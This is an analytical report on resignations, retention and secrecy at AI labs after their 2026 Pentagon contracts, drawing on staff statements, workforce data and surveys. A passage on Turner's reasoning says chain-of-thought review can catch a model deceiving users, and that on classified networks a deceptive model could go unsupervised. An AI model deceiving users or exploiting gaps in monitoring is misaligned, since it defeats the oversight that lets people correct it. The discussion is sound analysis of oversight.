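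The political climate had become much less tolerant of refusal. *Governance as a “Blocker”* says the January 2026 strategy that required "any lawful use" terms also treated testing and other oversight as "blockers" that a new Barrier Removal Board could waive. Google had spent years rebuilding its defence business, as Financial Express noted. It had also removed its pledge on weapons, so the 2026 protesters could not accuse it of breaking a current written promise.

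The government's treatment of Anthropic gave Google a strong reason not to back out of a deal, but it probably did not prompt Google to pursue one. On 26 February, the day before the government blacklisted Anthropic, Turner was already citing reports that Google was close to a classified agreement and had accepted "all lawful purposes" for unclassified work. By late April, Pichai had seen what could happen to a company that refused. An appeals court had left one of the designations in force, and Google had many other government contracts to lose.

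Google had rivals in 2018 too, since Maven continued after it left. By 2026, however, OpenAI had already signed a classified agreement. If Google had refused, the Pentagon would have lost one of several suppliers, and Google would have become a target alongside Anthropic.

The political climate and the change in the product are the most convincing reasons, because both had already changed Google's choice before Anthropic's blacklisting made refusal look more dangerous. Turner argued that Google might have formed a coalition with OpenAI and Anthropic if it had signalled early that it would refuse, and that the Pentagon would have found three leading labs harder to punish than one. OpenAI had already been under contract for two months when 600 employees wrote to Pichai.

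## Who resigned over military work, and what reasons did they give?

At least five named people resigned from OpenAI or Google in 2026 and publicly gave military work as a reason. Their objections differed. Press reports describe only one of them, Alex Turner, as a safety researcher. René Mayrhofer, who worked on Android rather than at DeepMind, objected to the same Pentagon contract as the DeepMind researchers.

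| Person and role | Company | Date | Deal objected to | Reason, in the person's own words | AI safety work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caitlin Kalinowski, head of robotics hardware | OpenAI | Announced 7–8 March 2026 | OpenAI's classified agreement | "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got" | No |
| René Mayrhofer, director of Android platform security | Google | Farewell letter, 18 May 2026 | Google's classified agreement | "I am a pacifist" | No, product security |
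| Alex Turner, research scientist | Google DeepMind | Left 9 June 2026 | Google's classified agreement | "Google DeepMind broke its founding promise" | Yes |
| Andreas Kirsch, senior research scientist | Google DeepMind | Early October 2026 | Google's classified agreement | Oversight was "not sufficient or meaningful enough" | Not reported |
| Sofia Liguori, research engineer | Google DeepMind | Last day, 20 October 2026 | Google's classified agreement and Project Nimbus | "makes it easier to escalate the brutality of war" | No, power grids |

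### Kalinowski's complaint about haste

Kalinowski did not oppose military work as such. According to the US public broadcaster NPR, she wrote that AI has an important role in national security, but that OpenAI had announced its Pentagon agreement before properly defining the guardrails. She was worried about surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and about weapons that kill without human authorisation. Anthropic had refused to support much the same uses, but Kalinowski's complaint was that OpenAI had not thought about them for long enough. She said she still had "deep respect" for Sam Altman and the team.

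She had joined OpenAI a month before the Anduril announcement and stayed for fifteen months after it. That fits her statement that she could accept some defence work, although she may have disliked the deal and kept quiet.

Altman largely conceded the point about haste, admitting in a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint that the rush to sign had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI published its amendment on surveillance on 2 March, and Kalinowski announced her resignation several days later, so the new wording evidently did not change her mind. She may have found it too weak, or thought that no amendment could repair a decision made in the wrong way.

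OpenAI replied that the agreement offered "a workable path" for responsible national security uses and made its red lines clear. It also promised to keep discussing the issue with employees and others. The reply described the limits but did not address Kalinowski's question of why the company had not settled them first. OpenAI published general principles on 8 July. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the company said in these principles that its contracts allow no use for mass domestic surveillance or for directing autonomous weapons, and that it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses. Publishing them before signing the agreement would have met at least part of her objection.

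### Four objections to Google's contract

Mayrhofer had run Android's platform security since 2017 and also held a tenured post at an Austrian university. In *Why I'm Forced to Say Farewell* (2026), he recalled that he and his family had qualms about the job even then, because Donald Trump was president, but that Google was "a different company" at the time. He sent colleagues his farewell letter three weeks after Google signed its classified agreement. Mint's *Google promised never to build AI weapons* quoted him saying he had decided long ago not to work for militaries "engaging in offensive warfare".

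He had other reasons too. As a European, he expected the Pentagon to use Google's products "directly against me and mine". He accused management of quietly giving up its goal of becoming carbon-neutral because AI needs so much energy, and of making such decisions without internal debate.

Google told Business Insider that it was "proud" to support national security and remained committed to the view that nobody should use AI for "domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weaponry without appropriate human oversight". That position might give some comfort to Americans worried about surveillance at home, but it gives none to Europeans who fear that the US military will spy on them.

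Turner's main complaint was about broken promises. In his article for Transformer, he cited the terms on which DeepMind's founders sold the lab in 2014, the lab's 2018 pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons, and the principles Google adopted that year. Demis Hassabis and Jeff Dean had also signed the pledge personally. Turner thought any signer who stayed should publicly explain how staying was consistent with the pledge, or admit they had dropped it.

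A signer of the pledge could answer that Google is supplying a general model, and that failing to forbid a weapon is different from supporting one. Turner anticipated this reply in *Why I left Google DeepMind*. He argued that Google had given up its ability to restrict uses while working for a military that openly wants autonomous weapons, so not knowing the details was no excuse. His argument about moral responsibility is convincing. It is less certain that Google has literally broken the pledge, because there is no public evidence that the Pentagon has put a Google model in an autonomous weapon. The 2014 promise was much broader, and its breach is hard to deny.

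Kirsch objected as soon as the contract became public. On 28 April he posted that he felt "incredibly ashamed" to be a senior research scientist at DeepMind and wondered how he was supposed to do his work that day, as IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026) reported. He resigned about five months later, mainly citing Google's weak oversight of the Pentagon's use of its AI.

Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military* also reported that Kirsch considered current models "not robust enough" for such work. Better oversight would not fully answer that objection, since a company can monitor a model closely and still be unable to prevent its mistakes. Anthropic had defended its limit on autonomous weapons with a similar argument about reliability.

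Liguori objected to military use itself, though her own work was on AI that routes power through electrical grids more efficiently. Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she could no longer stand working for a company that was going to help kill people. She used sick leave and holiday to stop working the day after Google announced the April agreement.

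She had opposed Google's work with Israel for much longer. After resigning, she told the broadcaster Democracy Now! that the company was "complicit in a genocide" in Gaza, HR NEWS reported in *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*. A United Nations commission of inquiry has accused Israel of genocide. Israel strongly rejects the charge, and Google rejects the premise that its technology is harming civilians.

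Liguori had considered leaving while on maternity leave. A colleague who was quitting for ethical reasons put her in touch with the union drive, and she returned and spent another year organising. Her opposition to military work was a reason to stay during that year. She eventually decided that petitions were not enough and that staff should have gone on strike.

Google could have kept some of these people by changing the contract, but probably not all. A right to see and veto the Pentagon's uses would have addressed much of Kirsch's complaint. Turner had proposed binding limits that still allowed missile defence and other military work. Mayrhofer might have accepted a purely defensive project, since he specifically refused to support offensive warfare. Liguori would probably have left unless Google ended its work with both militaries.

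Google responded to the October resignations in general terms, telling the BBC that it follows "a consistent process" for reviewing public sector contracts against its usage policies and AI principles. It also said that employees have dedicated channels for raising concerns and that its policies forbid retaliation. A review before signing does not show Google what the military does with a model afterwards, which was Kirsch's point. It also does not address Liguori's objection to contracts that the process had already approved.

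### Max Schwarzer and other doubtful cases

OpenAI's vice president of research, Max Schwarzer, said on 3 March 2026 that he was leaving for Anthropic, four days after OpenAI announced its Pentagon agreement. The Wall Street Journal article linked his departure to the deal, reporting that at least two senior employees had resigned since then, "citing values and principles". It described only Kalinowski and Schwarzer.

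Schwarzer wrote that many of the people he most trusted had joined Anthropic, and that he admired its "talent, research taste and values". He also wanted to return to doing research himself. His quoted post does not mention the Pentagon. By "values" he could have meant Anthropic's refusal to drop its red lines, which was in the headlines that week, or its reputation for caution, which was years older. Senior researchers usually need longer than four days to arrange a move to a rival, though Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon had been public for weeks. The Pentagon deal may have influenced him, but without a statement from him saying so, his move does not count as an attributed departure.

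Dean's departure from Google in August is another doubtful case, because nothing public ties it to the Pentagon deal. Turner thought that Dean had honoured his pledge by leaving, but Dean could have acted in line with the pledge and still left for other reasons. Fortune (2026) reported his departure alongside a reshuffle that put Koray Kavukcuoglu in charge of DeepMind's daily operations. Four days later, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) described DeepMind's internal troubles. Dean also planned to found a start-up.

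The press also reported Kirsch's resignation months before it happened. In June, Business Today's *Google Management has lost its moral compass!* (2026) said that he had cited a similar reason to Mayrhofer's for leaving the company, but at that point he had only criticised the deal. Turner still described him as a current DeepMind scientist in July, and he did not resign until October.

Later reports were more definite than the BBC's that the DeepMind workers had already resigned. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) quotes the BBC as having spoken to several workers who had "either recently resigned" or were in the process of leaving. Financial Express changed this to say that several employees had already resigned in recent weeks. On 1 December, Dennis (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineers Quit Over Military AI*, likewise wrote that several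 scientists and engineers had quit in protest, but named only Liguori and Kirsch. The BBC's other sources may well have left by then, but nobody has published their number, and no other names had appeared by early December.

In July, Turner wrote that he knew of only one other person who had quit over Google's deal, Mayrhofer, which suggests that few people left in the first months. Turner's petition had put him in touch with many objectors, so he was more likely than most to hear of other resignations, but he had left the company by then and could easily have missed people outside his circle.

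### Resignations over the danger of AI in general

Biddle contrasted Liguori with other researchers who quit in 2026 because they feared that AI might one day turn against humanity. That fear could be a good reason to leave even a lab that had never sold anything to the military, so counting their resignations with hers would exaggerate the effect of defence work.

Mrinank Sharma, who led the safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in early February 2026. The team's work included defences against people who might use AI to make biological weapons. He told colleagues that the world was in peril from AI and that he might study poetry. Gizmodo mocked his letter as vague, but the Wall Street Journal reported that he left partly because of a recent decision to modify a long-held safety policy.

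That was probably the rewrite, published later the same month, in which Anthropic dropped its general pledge to pause. If so, Sharma, a senior safety researcher, left over that change, and the departure had little to do with the Pentagon. The rewrite long predated Hegseth's ultimatum, which came two weeks after Sharma left.

Liguori told Democracy Now! that the danger comes from "a specific human choice" to build AI into weapons and other systems without firm limits. She thought worrying about rogue models lets company leaders avoid responsibility for their current decisions. In her resignation letter, she also called the race to deploy AI agents "a terrible idea" in present-day society and said she no longer believed DeepMind's technology would do more good than harm.

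The two kinds of concern overlap more for Kirsch and Turner. According to Virgilio's *Italiana Sofia Liguori lascia Google Deepmind per l'uso dell'AI in campo militare* (2026), Kirsch told the BBC that Google's governance was also too weak for the company to safely develop superintelligence, a future AI much more capable than people. A lab that cannot control how a customer uses today's models may struggle to make good decisions about far more dangerous ones.

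Turner gave a technical reason to connect the two. Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A trained reviewer who reads it can sometimes catch a model deceiving its users. Turner expected any credible argument that DeepMind's future models are safe to depend heavily on such checks. But Google cannot read what its models write on an isolated classified network, and he doubted that the military would have people trained to do it. A deceptive model would then work with little supervision, close to powerful decision-makers.

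His account of Google's access is partly a guess about the system's setup, and the military could train its own reviewers. Still, he has identified a way a defence contract could weaken protection against the general dangers of AI even if nobody used the model in a weapon. A safety researcher who left over this would have both kinds of reason, so attributing the departure to only one would be arbitrary.

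### Silent leavers

The number of public resignations is a minimum, because some people have good reasons to leave quietly. Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind employees resign over Pentagon AI deals, citing ethical concerns* reports that current and former employees told the BBC that speaking out could harm their careers. International Business Times UK quotes Liguori, who spoke despite restrictions in her contract, as saying that staff felt watched and feared retaliation. Google's policy against retaliation may protect people while they work there, but it cannot stop a future employer from declining to hire a well-known critic.

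Money also affects who speaks out. Cameron Chell, chief executive of the drone maker Draganfly, told Dennis that Google's objectors "can afford to have whatever position they want" because of their salaries. Chell has a financial interest in the debate because he sells AI-guided drones to the military, but he is partly right. Mayrhofer had a university post to fall back on. Turner turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team and published his essay while unemployed, which not everyone could afford to do. An engineer with a large mortgage or a visa tied to the job might wait for another offer and then leave without comment.

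The colleague who led Liguori to the union drive may be one such case. That person left for ethical reasons about a year before she did, which is public only because she mentioned it in an interview. HR NEWS did not name the colleague or say whether the reasons included military work.

Nobody knows what share of people who resign over military work speak publicly about it. If half do, the five named cases imply about ten resignations in total, and if only one in twenty does, they imply about a hundred.

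### Would they have left anyway?

A public reason may also be incomplete. People who leave for several reasons tend to stress the one that reflects best on them, and principle sounds better than exhaustion. DeepMind staff had ordinary reasons to leave in 2026, including the burnout and missed deadlines that Nolan described. People who do leave on principle may also keep quiet about it. Someone who quits over a defence contract to join a rival, for example, may prefer praising the new employer to attacking the old one.

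Three of the five had objected before they resigned, which makes their stated reasons more credible. Kirsch had objected for five months, Turner had campaigned against the deal since February, and Liguori had been organising for about a year. There is less of a record of earlier objections from Kalinowski and Mayrhofer, but neither had much time. Kalinowski quit about a week after OpenAI announced its agreement, and Mayrhofer sent his letter within three weeks of Google's. No evidence has emerged that any of the five invented or exaggerated their reasons.

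Even a sincere reason for resigning does not show how long the person would otherwise have stayed. Turner wrote that he had begun to think about leaving in February, when he realised that Google would probably sign, and that he might do better safety work elsewhere. He thought he would have stayed "a few more months" if Google had not signed. By that estimate, DeepMind lost a few months of a safety researcher's work because it signed. The full loss may be larger, because the prospect of the deal had first made him think about leaving.

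## Do workforce figures show an effect on hiring and retention?

The published figures do not show that defence work has made it harder for any frontier lab to hire or keep staff. The retention data mostly come from before the large contracts, and a few dozen departures over defence work would be undetectable among the hundreds of people who leave a big lab each year for other reasons. Surveys show that AI professionals object much more to some military uses than to others, but the two most detailed are from 2019 and 2020.

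### Retention by lab

The most widely quoted figures come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public LinkedIn profiles. SignalFire (2025) found that 80 per cent of new employees at Anthropic were still there two years after joining, compared with 78 per cent at Google DeepMind, 67 per cent at OpenAI and 64 per cent at Meta. The Meta figure covers the whole company because LinkedIn does not list its AI staff separately. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, the Anthropic employees in the sample joined between 2021 and early 2023.

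Someone who joined OpenAI in June 2022 would have reached the two-year mark six months before the Anduril announcement, and even the latest arrivals reached it only a few months afterwards. The figures therefore cannot measure the effect of the Anduril deal or any later contract. They are more useful as a baseline, because they suggest that OpenAI was already losing new staff faster than Anthropic and DeepMind before it had a large military customer.

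Anthropic was also doing national security work by the end of that period, so defence work alone cannot explain why it kept more of its staff than OpenAI did. Later comparisons have the same problem. Semafor's *Anthropic’s popularity surges amid Pentagon rift* (2026) relayed an estimate by the writer Scott Alexander that defence contracts were perhaps 5 per cent of Anthropic's business. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, September 2026) reported the Pentagon technology chief's statement that 90 per cent of the classified AI workload had left Anthropic, so the company must have handled much of that work before the break.

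Some of the gaps between labs are also too small to mean much. If SignalFire's Anthropic sample contained 150 people, chance alone could move the retention rate by six or seven percentage points either way, so a two-point lead over DeepMind would not be evidence of a real difference. The 13-point lead over OpenAI is harder to attribute to chance. But people can stay for reasons other than contentment, and Fortune (2025) noted that AI companies were using strict noncompete agreements and very high pay to keep researchers.

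The next edition of SignalFire's report, SignalFire (2026), came out in June 2026 but has no retention figures for individual labs, so it does not settle the question. The newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer has since repeated the 2025 percentages without adding new data.

### A newer count of arrivals and departures

In August 2026, the British company Zeki Data compiled a rival dataset from public information on 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported that DeepMind hired about 12 such people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026.

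The table shows Zeki's ratios beside SignalFire's retention rates. The yearly losses are rough estimates from those retention rates, assuming people left at the same pace in both years.

| Lab | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Implied loss per year | Hires per leaver (Zeki, in Nolan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 22, in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | About 2, in the third quarter of 2026 |
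| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 5.7, in 2025 |
| Meta | 64%, whole company | 20% | 3, in 2025 |

A lab can have a high number of hires per leaver just because it is growing quickly. Zeki found that Anthropic's research and engineering staff had grown by about 152 per cent a year since 2022, compared with 27 per cent at DeepMind. Suppose two labs are equally good at keeping staff, and each starts the year with 1,000 researchers and loses 100 of them. To grow by 152 per cent, the first must hire 1,620 people, or about 16 for each leaver. To grow by 27 per cent, the second must hire only 370, or about four for each leaver.

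For the same reason, DeepMind's fall from 12 to two could reflect slower hiring as well as more departures. Nolan gave only the first and last values, so we can't tell whether the decline sped up after Google signed its classified agreement in April 2026. A sharp drop that quarter would have been better evidence of an effect than a steady decline over three years.

The destinations of DeepMind's leavers are more informative. Over the previous 12 months, 25 per cent had gone to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. Meta and OpenAI both supplied models for military use, so the 35 per cent who joined them were probably not leaving to avoid defence work. About eight of the 12 months also came before Google signed.

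Five current and former employees gave Nolan other explanations for the departures. They cited large cash offers from rivals, low morale, frustration with Google's place in the AI race, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before a stock market listing. Researchers also complained that DeepMind had moved from open-ended science towards building products. Nolan's account does not include military work among the reasons.

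Military work may still have been a reason for some departures. Zeki compiled its data two months before Kirsch and Liguori resigned. It also left out managers and executives, so its data may not include Kalinowski and Mayrhofer. Of the five people known to have publicly blamed military work for their departure in 2026, Turner may be the only one in the data.

### How big would an effect have to be?

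This kind of loss is hard to see in company-wide totals. Suppose, for example, that a lab has 4,000 employees, each with a 10 per cent chance of leaving in a given year, close to the 9 per cent that SignalFire reported in 2026 for engineers at 12 large technology companies. On average, 400 people would leave that year.

The number of people leaving would vary by chance even if nothing at the lab changed, with a standard deviation of √(4,000 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 19. Between 380 and 420 people would leave in roughly two years out of three, and between 360 and 440 in about 19 years out of 20.

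If three employees publicly blamed a defence contract for their resignations, as three did at DeepMind in 2026, they would make up 0.75 per cent of the 400 leavers. If nine more people left quietly over the contract for every one who spoke out, the lab would have lost 30 people because of it. A total of 430 leavers would still look unremarkable, because chance alone would produce at least that many about one year in 17.

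A rise of fewer than about 40 would therefore be hard to distinguish from chance. Even if the real increase were 40, the observed rise would reach 40 only about half the time, because random variation can also lower the total.

In practice the test would be even harder, because an analyst would not know that the normal figure was exactly 400 and might have to use the previous year's total, which also varies by chance. The increase would then need to be about 54 to stand out. People also leave in groups. The Nobel laureate John Jumper moved from DeepMind to Anthropic in June 2026, and two colleagues from his AlphaFold protein research soon followed. Even if departures rose by 100, the analyst would still have to separate the effect of a contract from that of a rival's pay offer.

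A lab could learn more from its own records. About 225 DeepMind employees were among the early signers of the April letter to Google's chief executive. At a 10 per cent leaving rate, about 22 of them would leave within a year, with a standard deviation of less than five, so ten extra departures would be noticeable. They would not prove that the contract caused people to leave, because people who sign protest letters may be more willing to quit anyway. Google could reduce that problem by comparing the signers with similar colleagues who did not sign, though staff might reasonably object to being tracked by their employer.

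### When a small loss matters

Three departures among 4,000 employees could still do serious damage if all three came from one safety team. Suppose the team has 40 members and normally loses four a year. Three more departures would raise its losses to seven, more than a sixth of the team, while barely changing the lab's total. But the team would lose seven or more people by chance about one year in ten, so even its own figures would not establish the cause.

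Senior staff are also harder to replace. Nolan noted that relatively few people have the experience to train and improve the most advanced models. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said that researchers who leave to start companies often take friends with them. The paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's best-known scientific system, lists 29 authors, 13 of whom have left the lab. Nobody has attributed those departures to defence work, but they show that a lab can lose nearly half of a specialist group while its total staff keeps growing.

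A resignation can also change the mix of views among a lab's staff in a way that retention figures would not record. If a lab replaces an objector with an equally skilled researcher who accepts military work, its headcount and technical ability stay the same, but management faces less opposition to the next contract.

So far, Turner is the only safety researcher whose departure from a lab is known to have been publicly attributed to a defence partnership, and he would probably have left within months anyway.

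### Which military uses do AI professionals oppose?

Two surveys asked AI professionals about specific military uses of AI before language models became widespread. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. They contacted 3,030 people in September and October 2019, and 524 (17 per cent) answered at least part of the survey.

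Survey respondents said whether they supported or opposed researchers in their country working on particular technologies for its military or intelligence agencies. Each person was asked about two of three uses. The survey defined lethal autonomous weapons much as the Pentagon's directive does.

Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) surveyed AI professionals at American companies between March and May 2020 for *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*, a study published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. They emailed about 4,000 people in six metropolitan areas, and 160 responded, a rate of 4 per cent.

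Aiken and colleagues first asked how people felt about working on a Pentagon-funded AI project. About 38 per cent were positive, nearly 40 per cent neutral and fewer than a quarter negative. They then randomly assigned each respondent one of five hypothetical contracts and asked how willing they would be to work on it. The table combines the main results from both surveys.

| Use | Survey | Result |
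|---|---|---|
| Forecasting extreme weather for US disaster relief | Aiken and colleagues | 86% willing to work on it, out of 21 people |
| The same for global disaster relief | Aiken and colleagues | 81% willing, out of 26 |
| Augmented reality headsets for US soldiers in battle | Aiken and colleagues | 42% willing, out of 19 |
| Military logistics | Zhang and colleagues | 6% strongly opposed |
| Surveillance tools for intelligence agencies | Zhang and colleagues | 20% strongly opposed |
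| Lethal autonomous weapons | Zhang and colleagues | 58% strongly opposed |

Opposition rose as the work came closer to killing people, and it was strongest when the machine chose the target. On average, Zhang and colleagues' respondents slightly supported work on logistics. In Aiken and colleagues' survey, just over 40 per cent of those who answered the question said they would be more willing to take Pentagon work if the project were defensive rather than offensive. A lab that said its models would help only with shooting down hostile drones could therefore expect less opposition than one that let them choose human targets.

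The samples were too small or too selective to give exact levels of support. The 42 per cent for battlefield headsets represents eight people, and the true share among similar professionals could be anywhere from about 20 to 64 per cent. Only 4 per cent of those invited responded, and people with strong views may have been more likely to do so. Aiken and colleagues tested for this by removing references to defence and security from some invitations, which made no noticeable difference to the response rate. Zhang and colleagues surveyed many more people, but about 80 per cent of them worked in academia, where a Pentagon contract may be easier to avoid.

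Other research from the time supports the broad pattern. A study by the research organisation RAND found no unbridgeable gap between Silicon Valley and the Pentagon, according to *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley* (Edwards, 2022). CSET compared its own survey with RAND's and concluded that most technology professionals in both were willing to work on Pentagon projects, though their answers varied with the intended use.

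### Would they really resign?

In Zhang and colleagues' survey, 31 per cent said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. If staff at a lab of 4,000 did so at the same rate, that would be 1,240 people. No frontier lab has reported resignations or threats on that scale after signing with the Pentagon.

Two differences partly explain the gap between the survey answer and the labs' experience. The survey question combined resignations with threats to resign, which are much easier to make. Respondents were also imagining a direct decision to work on autonomous weapons, whereas Google and OpenAI agreed to supply general models. An employee who would quit over a weapons project might stay at a company whose model could later become part of one.

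The other survey, by Aiken and colleagues, found a much milder response to five hypothetical contracts, none of which was for autonomous weapons. If their employer bid for such a contract, 36 per cent of respondents said they would express interest in working on it, 24 per cent would do nothing and 20 per cent would avoid the project. Resigning or threatening to resign was among the least popular choices.

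In Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey, 59 per cent of respondents supported Google's decision to leave Project Maven and only 9 per cent opposed it. Respondents also rated OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft among the more trustworthy technology companies. Google, OpenAI and Microsoft have since signed classified agreements, so neither result is a reliable guide to opinion today. The surveys also treated logistics and weapons as separate projects, so respondents could accept one and refuse the other, which is not possible under an "any lawful use" contract.

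The difference between uses in the older results has probably held up better than the exact percentages. Liguori describes a similar difference at DeepMind in 2026, with wide agreement on limiting autonomous weapons and more disagreement about military work in general. Rocco's *New Poll*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, is more recent but covers voters rather than AI staff. It reports that 75 per cent of Americans agreed that decisions to use lethal force should involve meaningful human judgment, which is weak evidence of what a researcher would do when offered a job at OpenAI.

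### Did the dispute help Anthropic recruit?

The Wall Street Journal article in Mint said in March 2026 that Anthropic's standoff with the Pentagon had given the company a "momentary advantage" in the competition for staff, but the evidence for this was thin. The article named two senior people who left OpenAI, but only Schwarzer went to Anthropic, and his reasons are unclear. It gave no figures for applications, job offers or hires before and after the break with the Pentagon.

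Anthropic had been winning the competition for engineers for years. SignalFire found in 2025 that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to move the other way, and nearly 11 times more likely in the case of DeepMind. Part of that gap may come from company size. If DeepMind had five times as many engineers as Anthropic and everyone was equally likely to switch, five would join Anthropic for each one who left it for DeepMind. SignalFire expected some imbalance because DeepMind was larger and Anthropic was a fashionable young company, but it also credited Anthropic's culture, especially the freedom it gave researchers.

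In the summer of 2025, Meta offered some researchers at rival labs pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Amodei said at an investment bank's conference that Anthropic had lost only two employees to Meta, compared with "several dozen" from OpenAI, though he had good reason to present his company as stable. Anthropic refused to match the offers, which he said would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached, according to OODA Loop. OpenAI responded with bonuses and later let new employees start earning shares sooner. Anthropic won its own Pentagon award that July, so a refusal to do military work can't explain why its staff stayed.

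By January 2026, before the dispute became public, a SignalFire article had put Anthropic's offer acceptance rate at 95 per cent, so the dispute could not have raised it much. It might have attracted more or better applicants, but no published figures show whether it did.

The dispute may also have indirectly helped Anthropic recruit. SignalFire suggested that engineers like to join companies whose products they use and admire, and Claude became much more popular with the public during the dispute. But recruits who came for Anthropic's values might have been attracted by its safety research rather than its red lines. Former OpenAI researchers founded the company in 2021 because they thought OpenAI was not taking safety seriously enough, and it had attracted like-minded people ever since.

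Share value is an equally plausible explanation. When Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October 2026, some investors valued it at about $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. Reports earlier in the year had put its valuation at just over $900 billion. Ignoring dilution from new shares, an employee's stake worth $600,000 at the earlier valuation would have been worth about $1 million by October. That increase could appeal to an engineer who has no opinion about the Pentagon. The same investors had valued the company at roughly $2 trillion a week before, so the gain was not secure.

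Researchers also move for the work, sometimes to a lab with a large defence business. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) described how a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines left because the role was affecting her health and she wanted a more focused job. Days later, The Information reported that she was returning to OpenAI to study how AI systems could help improve their successors. The classified agreement OpenAI had signed five months earlier evidently did not deter her.

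### Recruits who want defence work

Defence contracts may attract some people and drive others away. When Aiken and colleagues asked for the best reason to work on a Pentagon AI project, about 65 per cent of respondents mentioned doing good, most often for their country. Another common reason was research, including access to military drones, unusual data and computing power that few other employers could offer. Respondents who had worked on Pentagon projects were more positive than those who had not, though they may have taken that work because they already approved of it.

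The survey is evidence of interest, but not of actual recruitment. Respondents were considering a project at their current employer and were not asked whether a defence contract would make them join a frontier lab. The survey also covered only people working in the United States, and 81 per cent of those who gave their citizenship were American. Appeals to serving the country might work less well at DeepMind's London headquarters.

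Some people who object to military work may never apply to a lab that does it, so they would not appear in any retention figure. Some of Aiken and colleagues' respondents said that concerns about the Pentagon had already affected their choice of employer. Labs could estimate how many people they lose over defence work by asking candidates why they turned down offers, and could ask new recruits whether it had attracted them.

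## Does military work change what labs publish and what staff may say?

Defence work directly limits what labs and their staff may say through classification. Once a model runs on a classified network, the law forbids people to reveal what happens there unless the government agrees. Labs also keep secrets from their competitors, and some have forbidden staff to criticise the company. These practices did not begin with defence contracts, but they also reduce what the public can learn about those contracts.

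| Cause of silence | What it covers | Who can lift it | Does defence work cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | How the military uses a model on a secret network, and how the model performs there | The government | Yes |
| Commercial secrecy | Training methods, unpublished research, product plans and many contract terms | The company | Not usually, though a military customer can add a reason |
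| Employment contracts | Confidential facts, and sometimes any criticism of the company | The company, or in some cases a court | No |

### What outsiders cannot see on a classified network

While the Pentagon was using Claude, the department and the cloud providers tested each new version without Anthropic's supervision. If a test had shown that the model often confused two types of vehicle, the Pentagon could have classified the result. An Anthropic employee with a clearance might have learned the details but could not have shared them with a colleague without one. The people who write the lab's public safety reports might never have heard of the flaw. The cleared employee could perhaps have designed an unclassified test that reproduced the mistake, but only if officials allowed it.

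Records of misuse are also hidden. A lab can count how often people try to misuse its public product and publish the total. Anthropic could not do this for Claude Gov because it had no access to the monitor's risk scores. OpenAI says it runs its own filters on the Pentagon's classified system, so it should have these figures. It may need permission to release them.

The most serious gap in public information is probably about failures. When a public chatbot gives dangerous advice, the user can save the conversation and a journalist can try to reproduce it. After a military strike, survivors usually cannot tell whether a model helped choose the target. Even Amodei said he did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with the strike on the school in Minab.

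Some people outside the Pentagon, including members of Congress, inspectors general and judges, can still examine classified material and could find a failure that a newspaper would miss. But a senator who reads a secret test report normally cannot quote it in a public debate about whether the military should keep using the system.

Classification does not explain why so much of the contracts remains secret. OpenAI published the main clauses of its classified agreement a day after signing, so the Pentagon evidently does not treat every term as secret. Google has published none of its agreement, so outsiders depend on press reports and staff. Alex Turner, then a DeepMind researcher, summarised the agreement on X, and Fortune (2026) quoted his statement that Google "affirms it can't veto usage". Turner later wrote that Google never announced the deal internally, so many employees probably learned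 about it from the press or from each other.

According to Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*, departing staff thought the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons were weaker in practice than Google claimed. Outsiders cannot tell who is right without the full contract and some record of how the military uses the models. Google could probably publish more of the contract if the Pentagon agreed, but only the government can release the classified records.

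### Do government models come with safety reports?

When a lab releases a new model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on how it tested the model and what risks remain. Anthropic said in its announcement of Claude Gov that it had tested the models rigorously, but it gave no results.

A system card for an ordinary Claude model is only a partial guide to Claude Gov. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), Claude Gov has "different safeguards than the civilian models" and can analyse documents marked "Top Secret". The ordinary card would not show how those differences affect the model's behaviour, and Anthropic's public risk reports might not cover Claude Gov either.

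Much of what the public knows about Claude Gov comes from the lawsuit. Anthropic needed to show the court that it could not sabotage a deployed model, so it described the monitoring system and contractual limits in sworn evidence. Without the dispute, it would have had little reason to publish those details.

OpenAI's public system cards may be a better guide to what the Pentagon receives than Google's, since OpenAI says it is not supplying models with their guardrails off. Google reportedly has to adjust its filters when the government asks, so its public card could describe the model accurately but be wrong about the protections around it in government use.

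Labs could publish safety reports on government models without revealing military operations. For example, Anthropic could test a government version with unclassified questions before delivery and report how often it wrongly refused a request or gave dangerous help. Some results might help an enemy find a weakness, but the company could withhold the exact questions and still publish the failure rates.

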